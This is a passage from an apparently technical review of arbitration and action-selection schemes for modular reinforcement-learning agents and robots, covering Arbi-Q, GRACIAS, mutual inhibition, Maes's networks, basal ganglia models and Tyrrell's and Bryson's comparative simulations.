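Arbi-Q also loses some of the reduction in table size that makes modules attractive. Two modules with 625 states and four actions each need 5,000 values in total. An arbiter that uses the full world state has 15,625 states and two modules to choose from, which adds 31,250 values. The total of 36,250 is still below the 62,500 that a single learner would need, but with four modules the arbiter's table alone would be as large as the single learner's.

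Arbi-Q is also a form of command selection, so in the steering example it can choose Goal's +10 or Avoid's −20, but never the compromise at +20.

### Learning weights instead of picking a module

Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the arbiter's separate reward but let it blend the modules' values. In their method, GRACIAS, the arbiter looks at the state and gives each module a weight between 0 and 1. The agent then takes the action a that maximizes

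Σᵢ wᵢ(s) Qᵢ(s, a)

and the arbiter learns which weights bring the most global reward. Greatest mass is the special case in which all the weights are equal, and Arbi-Q the case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

The weights can undo a difference in scale. With Goal's values ten times too large and Avoid's weight at 1, any weight for Goal between about 0.03 and 0.53 restores the compromise in the open case. In the wall case, a weight of 0.1 gives −20. Because the weights depend on the state, the arbiter can learn a different setting for each case. But weights can't produce every compromise. If two modules value three actions at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), no weights make the third action win.

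The arbiter and the modules learn at the same time, so the effect of any given set of weights keeps changing. Gupta and colleagues have the modules learn faster than the arbiter, so the modules' values stay almost settled as the arbiter changes. They prove that this converges under standard assumptions, but only to a local optimum, and the proof covers a simpler setting than the neural networks they use.

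They tested the method on a version of the rabbit's world, a racetrack and the Atari game Qbert, with five training runs per method. Reward scale did not affect Arbi-Q across the five scales tested in the rabbit's world, but Arbi-Q always learned slowly and settled on a poor policy. These results do not contradict the 2019 result for Arbi-Q, although the introduction seems to when it says that earlier approaches "significantly degrade in performance" if reward scales differ.

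| | Simpkins and Isbell | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How modules learn | Tables | Neural networks |
| Greatest mass uses | Sarsa | Q-learning |
| Module with oversized rewards | Wolf | Food (rabbit's world) |
| Effect of scale on Arbi-Q | None | None |
| Arbi-Q against greatest mass, comparable scales | Similar final score | Slower and worse |

The two studies therefore agree about scale but not about how well Arbi-Q performs. Gupta and colleagues give a plausible reason for the difference: in their world the wolf follows the rabbit almost constantly, so it is never safe to put the food module in charge, and the rabbit doesn't eat while the wolf module is in control. They also noticed that the 2019 learning curves have different horizontal scales, and that Arbi-Q was orders of magnitude slower than greatest mass in that study too.

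GRACIAS did well at every reward scale. When one module was already trained, GRACIAS learned faster, but greatest mass still did poorly with mismatched scales. The size of GRACIAS's advantage over greatest mass is harder to judge, because Gupta and colleagues deliberately chose reward settings on which greatest mass did badly. With matched scales, greatest mass learned slightly faster at first because it had no weights to learn. It still failed on Qbert, probably because each module's importance there changes from state to state, while greatest mass always weights the modules equally.

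### Who writes the global reward?

Both methods require someone to write a reward for the agent as a whole. Simpkins and Isbell call this a small burden but admit it isn't obvious how to do it. They suggest asking why the agent should avoid wolves or eat at all (to live longer), or imagining the agent's score in a video game.

Their own reward shows how much the choice of such a number matters. A meal earns the rabbit 0.5 more than an uneventful step, and meeting the wolf loses it 0.5. One meal therefore makes up for one death, which may suit a game in which the rabbit reappears elsewhere. For a vehicle, the same reward would let one delivery make up for one collision. The modules' designers no longer need to agree on a scale, but only because someone else has already decided how much each module's success is worth.

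A sceptic could also argue that if the global reward is right, a single learner could train on it directly, without modules. Gupta and colleagues' single learner eventually reached about the same performance as GRACIAS on all three tasks. The modules made learning faster and made it possible to reuse training from elsewhere.

A global reward is still useful, and it requires less central judgement than greatest mass does. One person writes one reward and can leave the rewards inside the modules alone. Under greatest mass, that person would have to read every module's rewards and rescale them whenever one changed. But the designer still has to revise the global reward for each new purpose, though not for a new module that serves an old one. In one of Simpkins's programming tasks, for example, the rabbit must also find a mate. An arbiter whose reward covers only food and wolves would give a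 mating module control only when its moves happened to help with one of those.

### Recent work avoids the problem more often than it solves it

In several modular learners from 2026, the modules' scales are comparable because the modules were designed together. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) gives each robot one learner for each direction its sensors face. All the learners receive the same reward, so their values are in the same unit. The robot then fuses their preferred actions, which works only if the actions are composable.

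*Insect-inspired Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Active Flow Control* (2026) uses four controllers for fluid and heat, with roles such as transport and suppressing recirculation. Each returns an action code and a priority. An arbiter splits the weight between a goal group and a safety group, then divides each group's share among its controllers, with no handwritten rules for particular situations. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* trains its controllers and arbiter together with one total loss. Joint training can bring priorities onto a common scale, but a controller from another project would not have been trained with the others. The weights depend on exponentials of the priorities, so two controllers with priorities of 1 and 0 get 73 and 27 percent of the weight. If the first controller used a scale ten times larger, its priority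 would be 10 and it would get over 99.99 percent.

*Policy Aggregation* (2024) combines whole policies, which set the probability of every action in every state, and requires that no other policy be better for one participant without being worse for another. This is more like agreeing on a contract in advance than arbitrating each step. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows that combining subagents can leave every one of them strictly better off, but only if there are three or more outcomes and the combination doesn't average their probabilities. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because it shows that all members of some groups can gain, not that one rule works for every group.

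### Modules that discount the future differently

Even a perfect common unit leaves one conflict between separately designed modules. A designer also chooses the discount factor, which sets how much a module cares about later rewards. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that can work or play at each step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Adding the two long-run values gives:

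| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the next day the agent faces the same table and plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans, even though each module's preferences are consistent and the sum looks reasonable at every step.

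Pitis proves that the problem is more general than this particular sum. If each objective and the combination satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and the combination ranks two options equally whenever every objective does, then a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the combined value is a weighted sum, with the same weights in every state. If the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions must also match its preferences tomorrow, the combination needs its own discount factor, which must equal the factor of every objective with a non-zero weight. No such combination exists if those factors differ. Economists had already met the same difficulty in public policy. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) recounts that a planner who combines the preferences of people with different discount rates can become inconsistent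 over time.

The agent can avoid this problem by remembering one extra number per objective. In the example, play loses value faster than work, so after each step the agent multiplies play's weight by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. On the second day, another round of play followed by work is worth 0.28 + 2.70 = 2.98, less than the 3.00 for working at once, so the agent keeps to its plan.

This remedy would be dangerous with some modules. A designer might reasonably give Avoid a short horizon, because collisions happen within seconds, and Goal a long one. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, Avoid's weight would fall to about 0.3 percent of its starting value after ten steps, and the vehicle would consistently follow a plan that ignores obstacles. For cases where later generations deserve a fair share, Pitis proposes historical discounting instead, and accepts some inconsistency in return.

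The difficulty remains even when the rewards are identical, as in an example from *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) where Alice and Bob share one agent but Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The agent should stay in one state for a number of steps that depends on both factors, so it has to count its steps. If the factors were equal, the best choice would depend only on the current state. The simplest solution for a designer who controls the training is to require one discount factor for every module. A module already trained with a different one must be retrained.

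## Is a central arbiter needed?

Arbi-Q and GRACIAS both leave the decision to a single arbiter. Modules can also settle a conflict among themselves, through links that let each one weaken the others. Brooks's suppression wires are a one-way version of these links, so a suppressed module cannot suppress the other in return. Under mutual inhibition, links run in both directions between every pair of modules, and the winner depends on how active each module is at the time.

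For example, suppose two modules start with activities of 1.0 and 0.8, and at each step each module loses half of the other's activity, down to a minimum of zero. After one step the activities are 0.6 and 0.3, and after two they are 0.45 and 0. The stronger module always loses less than the weaker one, so its lead grows until the weaker one reaches zero. This takes longer when the starting activities are closer, with 1.0 and 0.99 taking five steps.

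Prescott (2007), in *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space?*, describes a circuit of this kind in the mammalian brain. Cells active during sleep and cells active during waking inhibit each other, which makes the change between states rapid. Another group of cells stabilizes the switch, because small disturbances would otherwise flip it.

Mutual inhibition moves the decision from an arbiter to the modules themselves, but the result may be the same. If Goal and Avoid compete using their best values in the open case (1.0 and 0.9), Goal wins and the vehicle hits the obstacle, as it does when an arbiter picks the highest value. If they compete using their W-learning losses (1.5 and 1.9), Avoid wins with or without an arbiter.

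### Counting the links

Mutual inhibition among n modules needs n(n − 1) links, because each module has a link to every other. A central arbiter needs 2n links, one to and one from each module. Prescott credits this comparison to Snaith and Holland (1990).

| Modules | Links, mutual inhibition | Links, central arbiter | Links to add one more module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 or 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 or 2 |
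| 10 | 90 | 20 | 20 or 2 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 200 | 200 or 2 |

The comparison assumes that every module inhibits every other. If ten modules formed five pairs and each competed only with its partner, they would need ten links, half as many as with a central arbiter. The count therefore favours an arbiter when most modules compete for the same motors, but is less informative about networks with few conflicts.

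### Maes's behaviour network

*How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989) proposed a network in which the choice of action emerges from modules that excite and inhibit each other. The links depend on what each module needs and does, so most pairs may not be linked. *Adaptive Action Selection* (Maes, 1991) explains the method with a robot that sands boards.

Each module has a list of conditions that must hold before it can act, a list of facts that its action should make true and a list of facts that it should make false. The module for picking up a board needs a board within reach and an empty hand. Its action makes "board in hand" true and the other two facts false. Each module also has an activation level, which the network updates at every time step:

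1. Every condition that currently holds raises the modules that need it.
2. Every goal raises the modules that would achieve it, in proportion to the goal's strength. Goals that the robot has already achieved lower the modules that would undo them.
3. A module that can act now passes part of its activation forward, to modules whose conditions it would fulfil. A module that cannot act yet passes part of its activation back, to modules that could fulfil its missing conditions. Every module also lowers those that would undo a condition it needs and already has.
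4. All levels decay, which keeps the total within bounds.
5. A module acts if its conditions hold, its level is above a threshold and no other such module has a higher level. Its level then returns to zero.

Suppose a board is within reach, the robot's hand is empty, and the goal of a sanded board has a strength of 40. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each true condition add 10, let modules pass on half of what they received in steps 1 and 2, and ignore decay.

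| Source of activation | Pick up board | Sand board | Put board down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Forward from "pick up board" | – | 10 | 10 |
| Back from "sand board" | 20 | – | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Can it act now? | Yes | No | No |

With a threshold of 35, the robot picks up the board. Sanding has a higher level but must wait until the robot is holding the board. The sanding module can then act, and it inhibits the module that would put the board down. The robot therefore picks up the board and sands it, although no component stores this two-step plan.

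With a threshold of 45, no module would act in the first round and activation would keep spreading. A higher threshold lets the network take longer sequences of actions into account, but slows the robot's reactions. Four other parameters set the influence of goals, the current situation, conflicts and activation left over from earlier steps. The leftover activation favours the plan under way, which should reduce chattering, and Maes suggests increasing its influence when sensors are unreliable.

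Maes found these parameters sometimes very difficult to set by hand, and hand-set values did not adapt when the task changed. The 1991 paper therefore adds a second network of the same kind, whose actions are to observe the first network and adjust its parameters.

A designer can add a module without drawing its links, because the links follow from the module's lists. But modules from different projects must use the same names for the same facts, just as modules that add their values must use the same unit. The links also carry only amounts of activation, so if two boards are within reach, the pick-up module cannot pass on which one it took. *Pronomes in Behavior Nets* describes research that began as an attempt to give such networks more sophisticated planning tasks.

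The network is not fully decentralized either. Decay depends on the total activation, and the last step compares all the modules that are ready to act, so some part of the program must read every module's activation level. Maes reports successful experiments on several example applications, and Tyrrell later tested the network against other schemes in a simulated world.

### The basal ganglia as a central selector

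In 2001, Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave published a model of the basal ganglia as a central selector. Each module sends the selector one number, its salience, which represents how strongly the current situation calls for the module's action. The selector needs no information about what the action is.

By default, the selector inhibits every module's access to the motors. A module's salience acts through two pathways. One reduces the inhibition of that module, and the other increases the inhibition of all modules. For the strongest module, the reduction outweighs the general increase, while weaker modules stay inhibited or become more so. A further pathway adjusts the balance to the number of competitors.

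*Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* describes how a robot turns these brakes into movement. Each module has a gate between 0 and 1:

gate = 1 − (current brake / resting brake)

The resting brake is the brake level when no module is competing. If the brake on a module falls to half that level, that module's gate is 0.5. The controller multiplies each module's motor command by its gate and adds the results. This is command selection when one gate is fully open and the rest are closed. With several gates partly open, it becomes a form of command fusion, with the usual danger that opposing commands cancel out. In the steering example, a gate of 1 for Goal's +10 and 0.5 for Avoid's −20 would add up to 0 degrees, straight at the obstacle.

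The selector requires all saliences to be on the same scale. In the robot, each module calculates its own salience as a weighted sum of sensor signals and internal drives, plus a bonus while it is in control. The designers tuned these weights by hand, so the robot does not test whether separately designed modules would produce comparable saliences.

### Robot tests with too little and too much dopamine

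Prescott's group based the robot's task on the behaviour of a hungry rat in an unfamiliar arena. The robot, a small Khepera with a gripper, had modules for seeking walls, following walls, seeking cylinders, picking them up and depositing them. The cylinders represented food, and the arena's lit corners represented safe places. Simulated fear started high and faded, while hunger grew until the robot deposited a cylinder in a corner. To succeed in a two-minute trial, the robot had to find and follow a wall, then carry a cylinder to a corner.

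In the brain, dopamine affects how easily the basal ganglia release an action. In the model, a parameter between 0 and 1 represents the dopamine level. A higher level strengthens the pathway that releases actions and weakens one that holds them back. The group ran at least five trials at each of 18 levels.

| Simulated dopamine | Behaviour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03–0.12 | Slow movement; long pauses at the lowest levels | All trials failed |
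| 0.15–0.18 | Some actions end too early | Mixed |
| 0.20–0.28 | One action at a time, at full strength | All 30 trials succeeded |
| 0.31–0.43 | Losing modules disturb the winner's movements | Mixed |
| 0.46 | The robot cannot grasp a cylinder | All trials failed |

At low levels, even the winner's gate opens only partway. At a level of 0.03, the robot stood still for an average of 38 seconds per trial, although its drives were strong enough to warrant action. At 0.12, it usually failed to raise its gripper after closing it on a cylinder. It then mistook its own lowered arm for an obstacle and circled until the trial ended.

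At high levels, losing modules' gates open too. While the robot followed a wall, for example, a weak command from the cylinder-seeking module could push it off course. Once it lost contact with the wall, the salience of wall-following dropped and another module took over. To check this explanation, the group ran another 90 trials in which the winner's gate was always 1 and the others were always 0. At levels of 0.40 and 0.43, the robot needed an average of 9.2 separate stretches of behaviour to finish its first round of avoidance and foraging, compared with 21.3 when several gates could open and a minimum of seven. Partial blending can therefore cause chattering as well as bad compromises.

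Stronger hunger had opposite effects at the two extremes. At 0.15, the robot succeeded more often when it found a cylinder late, because it was hungrier by then and the hunger opened the gate wider. At 0.40 and 0.43, it usually failed when it found one late, because hunger also strengthened the competing modules.

These tests show that a central selector can run a real robot reliably when one setting stays within a certain range. With 30 successes in 30 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10 percent. The tests also show a drawback of central control, since one wrong setting disrupted all five modules. The group didn't run the same modules under a priority order, so the tests don't show whether the selector does better than a simpler arbiter.

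The model also strongly favours the action in progress. In simulations without the robot, a competing action sometimes needed 176 percent of the current action's salience to replace it. Like a minimum run time, this could delay an emergency response. Prescott describes how fish deal with a similar problem. Two giant nerve cells take part in their fast escape turn, but a fish without these cells can still make the turn almost as well, so their main role may be to suppress competing behaviours. The halt signal in Brooks's robot Allen had a similar advantage, since no other module competed for its wire.

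### What each design loses when a part fails

Under either design, the other modules can carry on if one goes silent, and a module stuck at high activity can take over. The two designs differ more when a link breaks. Under mutual inhibition, a broken link can reverse the result. In the example with activities of 1.0 and 0.8, if the stronger module can no longer inhibit the weaker one, the stronger module's activity falls to 0.6, then 0.2, then 0, and the weaker module wins. With a central arbiter, a broken link from a module usually prevents only that module from acting.

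A failed central arbiter affects every module. In the basal ganglia model, if the selector stopped sending its braking signals, every gate would open fully and all the modules would drive the motors at once. If the signal permitted movement instead, as with Paikan and colleagues' collision detector, losing it would stop the robot.

Flatworms provide some evidence of what remains when a central selector is gone. In experiments that Prescott reviews, flatworms without a brain kept their local reflexes but lost the ability to put them in order and to stop them. They still made parts of their normal swimming and crawling movements but could not coordinate them. When an intact worm touches food with its rear edge, it turns, grasps the food with its front edge and passes it to its mouth. Worms without a brain passed the food directly to the mouth along their underside, and kept doing so after the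 gut was full.

Vertebrates seem to have a backup for the basal ganglia. Humphries, Gurney and Prescott (2005), in *Is there an integrative center in the vertebrate brain-stem?*, point out that rats without a working forebrain, and so without the basal ganglia, can still groom, walk, feed and defend themselves. They propose that the reticular formation, a network in the core of the brainstem, selects among these basic behaviours.

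Humphries and colleagues tested a model of the reticular formation in which 12 units choose a behaviour jointly. Each unit receives part of the sensory information and repeatedly exchanges estimates with the others. The model selects a behaviour once at least ten units favour it and at least ten reject each alternative. One or two faulty units therefore need not block a decision, but agreement can take too long. In 10,000 simulated contests among four behaviours, about 15 percent produced no decision within 30 steps, although the model's developer had claimed that it would always reach one. Some versions still worked well as robot controllers in a survival task.

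### Did wiring costs push brains toward central selection?

Prescott uses the link counts to explain why vertebrates have central selectors. Some jellyfish have no central selector. In *Aglantha digitale*, for example, the circuits for slow swimming and fast escape share nerve fibres and influence each other directly. As brains grow, however, distant regions cannot all keep direct connections to each other, because the wiring would take up too much space, but they still compete for the same muscles. Prescott concludes that central selectors such as the basal ganglia may have been nearly unavoidable as brains grew.

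The argument that a central arbiter saves wiring is plausible, but a brain could also save wiring by linking only the regions that often conflict. Vertebrates still use mutual inhibition in many places and fixed priorities between some levels of the nervous system, so central arbitration hasn't replaced those methods everywhere.

Prescott gives a different explanation for the first brains, based on work by Koopowitz and Keenan. When animals evolved left and right sides, the two sides needed to avoid working against each other. The flatworm brain fits this idea because many of its nerve cells connect one side of the body to the other. On this account, the need for coordination led to central control long before brains were large enough for the amount of wiring to be a problem.

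The number of links matters much less in software than in physical wiring. Mutual inhibition among 100 modules needs 9,900 links, but if each takes one multiplication and the agent updates them 30 times a second, the total is about 300,000 multiplications a second, which a modern processor can do easily. Links may be more of a problem when modules run on separate computers, since messages take time and can get lost. For engineers, the main difficulty is setting the links. If each has its own strength, adding an eleventh module means choosing or learning 20 new strengths and checking how they change the existing contests. Prescott also argues that a separate selector makes it easier to add, remove or change modules, and this reason applies to robots even when the links need little computation.

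### The 2026 insect-inspired controller

*Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (April 2026) combines local controllers with a learned arbiter. A simulated agent looks for food while avoiding obstacles and a predator. Four controllers, named stabilize, avoid, approach and explore, each output a priority and propose a forward speed and a turn. The arbiter converts the priorities into weights and uses them to blend the proposals. The controllers aren't fully independent, because they all receive signals from a shared command centre that combines the agent's sensory information, heading and memory.

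The study compared this design with two single networks of similar size, one without memory and one a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which carries information from one step to the next. All three trained with the same reinforcement-learning method on about 300,000 steps of experience per run.

| Controller | Average score, six runs | Standard deviation | Adjustable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect-inspired | −2,799 | 964 | 476,063 |
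| GRU | −3,778 | 628 | 464,133 |
| Network without memory | −4,728 | 772 | 438,021 |

Scores closer to zero are better. The network without memory trained unstably, so the GRU is the more useful comparison. The insect-inspired controller's lead over the GRU is suggestive but not conclusive, because each had only six runs and the scores varied widely. A standard t-test on these figures gives a p-value of about 0.07. The controller also had the best average in an earlier experiment with three runs each. Its scores varied least in that experiment but most in the larger one.

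Even the best controller performed poorly, with an average score of −2,799. Food added 10 points and each step close to the predator subtracted at least 26, so this score is equivalent to spending about 100 of an episode's 256 steps that close. Longer training might change both the scores and the ranking.

By the end of training, the arbiter typically gave almost all the weight to one controller, so the blend had in effect become command selection, which avoids the danger of averaging. This happened partly because the training penalized spreading the weight. The study doesn't report which controller led in which situations, and warns that decisive choices are not always well timed. It also didn't test the same controllers without the arbiter or with mutual inhibition, so the better scores could have come from the separate memory, the heading system or the command centre instead.

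## Which schemes did best when tested in the same world?

The insect-inspired controller beat two ordinary networks, but that test didn't compare ways of arbitrating among the same modules. Researchers usually test their own scheme on their own task, so scores are hard to compare between papers. One exception is the simulated house in which Humphrys compared several rules. Another came three years earlier, when Tyrrell built a simulated world for comparing schemes and tested five of them in it (*Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, 1993).

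### An animal with too much to do

A small simulated male animal lives on a grid of 25 by 25 squares for at most ten days, each 500 time steps long. It faces 13 problems, including finding food and water, keeping clean, watching for predators, staying off cliffs and reaching its den before dark. At every step it takes one of 35 actions, such as moving in one of eight directions, freezing or courting a mate. Its score is the number of times it mates before it dies, so survival helps only by giving it more chances to mate. It can't recognize anything more than three squares away or see beyond its own square at night, and it sometimes perceives a predator that isn't there.

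Tyrrell measured how much of the animal's time each problem required. With a simple scheme in control, the survival problems together needed about 109 percent of its time, and mating would ideally take another 14 percent. The animal therefore can't meet every need in full by dealing with one at a time. This gives an advantage to schemes that can find actions that serve two needs at once.

Luck also had a large effect on scores. Even with the best scheme, the standard deviation of individual animals' scores was almost as large as the average. Tyrrell therefore ran each scheme about 1,650 times in the standard world and about as often in each of three variants, which changed how the animal perceived, navigated or moved.

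### Tyrrell's results

| Scheme | How it chooses | Standard | Perception variant | Navigation variant | Movement variant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flow hierarchy | All needs influence every action | 8.09 | 3.61 | 8.16 | 13.38 | 8.31 |
| Drives | The strongest need picks the action | 6.44 | 3.29 | 6.41 | 8.78 | 6.23 |
| Strict hierarchy | One winner at each level, from needs down to actions | 6.69 | 3.48 | 6.48 | 7.79 | 6.11 |
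| Lorenz's model | Like drives, but unmet needs build up over time | 2.39 | 1.40 | 2.48 | 4.58 | 2.71 |
| Maes's network | Modules excite and inhibit one another | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The drives scheme and the strict hierarchy had average scores so close that the difference could be due to chance. The other differences between averages are far too large to explain that way.

Lorenz's model treats a need as a tank that fills while the need goes unmet and empties when the animal acts on it. In an early version, the urge to mate built up for so long that it outweighed fleeing from predators. Capping the tanks helped, but their levels still drifted away from the animal's actual needs. Tyrrell argues that only the animal's present state and prospects should count, not how long a need has gone unmet. The same fault could arise if designers raise a module's priority the longer it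 waits, to prevent starvation, where a module never gets control. A charging module whose priority rises as the battery runs down avoids this fault because its priority depends on the battery level rather than the time it has waited.

### Why the free-flow hierarchy beat the strict one

In a strict hierarchy, the animal first chooses one need, then one way of serving it, and then an action. The needs it doesn't choose have no further influence. In the free-flow hierarchy, which extends Rosenblatt and Payton's network, the animal makes no choice until the last level. Each need passes support or opposition down through intermediate options, such as approaching visible food, and the animal takes the action with the highest total.

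In the steering example, a strict hierarchy could steer only at +10 or −20, while a free-flow hierarchy could reach the compromise of +20, as voting does.

The top level of a strict hierarchy also needs nearly all the information that the lower levels use. For example, whether the animal should look for water now depends partly on whether there is any nearby. In a free-flow hierarchy, a sighting of water can go straight to the lower-level options it affects.

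Tyrrell's first free-flow version added up the support for each action, and its animals never mated. Many needs give the animal some reason to move, so moving always outscored eating, drinking and mating. Two changes solved this. One was a penalty on options whose benefit was delayed or uncertain, which made eating food underfoot count for more than walking toward distant food. The other, which Tyrrell calls "something of a fudge", replaced the sum with a value between the sum and the largest single contribution. If the animal sees food to the west, remembers food there and could also explore there, a plain sum counts its hunger three times, although one meal might satisfy it.

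The comparison between these two hierarchies is the best controlled of the set, because the strict one reused the other's nodes, connections and lower-level weights. But those weights had been tuned for free flow, and the strict version had no way to register opposition to an action, so choosing one need at the top may not explain the whole gap. Nearly two thirds of the free-flow hierarchy's average lead comes from the movement variant of the world, and in the perception variant the two schemes scored too closely to tell apart.

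### Why Maes's network came last

Maes's network was tried in four versions and with many settings, but its animals still mated only about once every four lifetimes. In *An Evaluation of Maes's Bottom-Up Mechanism for Behavior Selection*, Tyrrell (1994) argues that central parts of the design make it unsuitable for the kinds of problems animals face. The 1993 thesis explains the main faults.

The links carry activation but don't record which need it came from. Hunger excites the modules for eating cereal, eating fruit and catching prey. If no food is within reach, all three pass activation back to the module for approaching food. If each passes back 10, the sum of 30 is too high because it all comes from one need. Dividing by the number of links gives 10, which is better. But the module for exploring might receive 10 each from modules for food, water and mating, which are separate needs,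 so 30 is the right total there. No single rule suits both modules, and Tyrrell settled for averaging the results of summing and dividing.

The network also gives more activation to modules that lead up to a goal than to modules that achieve it. An animal that is equally hungry and thirsty, is standing on food and can see water should eat. But the drinking module can't act yet, so it passes activation back to the module for approaching water, which passes some forward again, and the two raise each other's activation every round. The eating module gets no such boost, because it can already act. In a simple case of this kind, Tyrrell calculated that approaching overtakes eating within five rounds, whatever the settings. The animals therefore seldom ate, drank or mated.

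These findings don't contradict the good results Maes had reported on planning problems. The network failed where many needs competed and many actions were possible at once.

### A hierarchy that follows one branch at a time

Bryson's 2000 conference paper, *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, tested a different kind of hierarchy in the same world. Its top level ranks drives by priority, from fleeing and mating down to sleeping at home. At every step, the drive in control resumes its plan of ranked options and short fixed sequences, such as picking a direction and then moving. The controller follows only one branch and ignores which actions would serve the other drives. The drives for returning home and checking for predators must wait at least five steps before acting again, which gives lower-priority drives a turn and reduces starvation.

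Bryson's first plan had the animal only find, court and inseminate mates. The animal lived less than half a day on average but scored slightly more than 2, about eight times the score of Maes's network and not far below that of Lorenz's model. Those two schemes had therefore gained little or nothing by also serving the animal's other needs.

The finished controller competed against Tyrrell's own code for the free-flow hierarchy, both with the original amount of food and with much less:

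| World | Bryson, normal food | Free-flow, normal food | Bryson, scarce food | Free-flow, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Perception variant | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Navigation variant | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Movement variant | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |
| Average | 8.51 | 8.31 | 8.32 | 6.08 |

With normal food, Bryson's controller won in three worlds and lost clearly in the fourth, and its overall lead was small enough to be due to chance. With scarce food, it won the same three by wide margins. Oddly, it scored higher in the navigation variant with scarce food than with normal food, and the paper doesn't explain why.

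### Does this overturn Tyrrell's conclusion?

One of Tyrrell's requirements for any good scheme was that it should not shut down all needs but one at the top level. Bryson's controller does shut down all but one, yet it performed at least as well overall, so an agent can do well in this world without meeting the requirement.

The two controllers' designers also tuned them differently, so the result doesn't establish that ignoring the other needs is better in itself. Tyrrell tried to set the free-flow weights with a genetic algorithm, but the scores were too noisy and the weights too numerous and interdependent, so he set them by hand through trial and error. Bryson's controller at first scored only about 65 percent as much as the free-flow hierarchy. Watching the animal step by step exposed several mistakes, such as freezing in front of predators that then killed it. A random search over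 six thresholds, with 4,400 trials, then raised the average score by 25 percent. Bryson's controller finally led by about 2 percent with normal food, so it would probably have lost without that search.

Bryson's controller also makes compromises. An early version often ran into cliffs and other animals while pursuing a mate, so the final one takes both into account when it picks a direction. Mating is the only drive in control while the animal pursues a mate, but hazards still affect where it goes, much as they did in the Avoid module of Brooks's robot Allen. In Crabbe's simulations, detours of this kind brought most of the benefit of compromise.

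Other comparisons also suggest that how a designer implements a scheme matters as much as which family it belongs to. The strict hierarchy and Bryson's controller both follow one branch at a time, yet they scored 6.11 and 8.51, a wider gap than that between the strict and free-flow hierarchies. The free-flow hierarchy's score rose from 0 to 8.31 once it had both the penalties and the new rule for adding up support.

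Bryson's stronger claim is that a simpler controller is easier to get right. Her controller had 26 thresholds and took about six days to program, spread over three weeks. The free-flow hierarchy had 264 weights, 75 of them with values other than 1 or −1. This advantage matters to anyone building an agent, even if a perfectly tuned free-flow hierarchy would score higher.

### What a single hand-made world leaves out

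Tyrrell warned against reading too much into the scores and compared the simulated world to a canary in a coal mine, which can signal a problem but can't prove there is one. The evidence against Maes's network is strong because it includes an explanation that applies in other worlds. The evidence for the free-flow hierarchy is weaker because its designer developed it in the same world used to test it.

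The tests left out some of the main schemes, including subsumption, which Tyrrell, according to Bryson, considered too loosely defined to count as an architecture for action selection. None of the tested schemes learned, and one person wrote all the modules for each controller and could put them on one scale. The results therefore provide little evidence about learned modules or modules from separate projects. With those, a free-flow hierarchy would have the same trouble with reward scales as any other scheme that sums. A strict ranking such as Bryson's would avoid that problem, but someone would still have to decide the order.

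### Agents that switch schemes while running

An agent can switch between schemes as it runs. Scheutz and Andronache sort schemes by whether they select one command or combine several, whether the decision comes from a separate component or from the wiring between modules, and whether the scheme can adapt while the agent runs. They found published examples of seven of the eight combinations. They found none that selects one command through wiring and can also adapt. The adaptive schemes they found only adjusted their settings and never switched from selecting one command to combining several.

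To find out whether such a change would help, Scheutz and Andronache simulated four kinds of agents that need food and water:

- The fuser always adds the pull of nearby food to the pull of nearby water.
- The selector always heads for whichever it needs more.
- The switching fuser adds the pulls, but goes for one resource alone when its supply becomes critically low.
- The switching selector heads for what it needs more, but adds the pulls when the other resource is much closer.

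The score was the number of agents alive after 10,000 steps, averaged over 40 runs. When each kind of agent lived only with its own kind and resources were scarce, the switching fuser did far better than the other three, which were about equal. Both switching kinds beat both fixed kinds when they shared a world with them, even though the switching selector had done no better than the fixed kinds when each lived separately. A scheme's ranking can therefore depend on which other agents are competing for the same food.

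These comparisons are better controlled than the one between Bryson's and Tyrrell's controllers, because the switching agents use the same parts as the fixed ones. But the switching fuser used hunger and thirst to decide when to switch, while the plain fuser did not use them at all, and this extra information could explain some of the switching fuser's lead. A fuser that gave more weight to the scarcer supply would have been a stronger baseline.

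Scheutz and Andronache also tested a real robot that had to reach an orange ball among obstacles and normally steered by adding vectors. In one experiment, the robot learned which sonar sensors it could ignore on a given route. Ignoring two of them cut its average time by 45 percent in one layout, which fits Bryson's view that an agent can do better with less information. But the robot bumped into obstacles in six of those ten runs.

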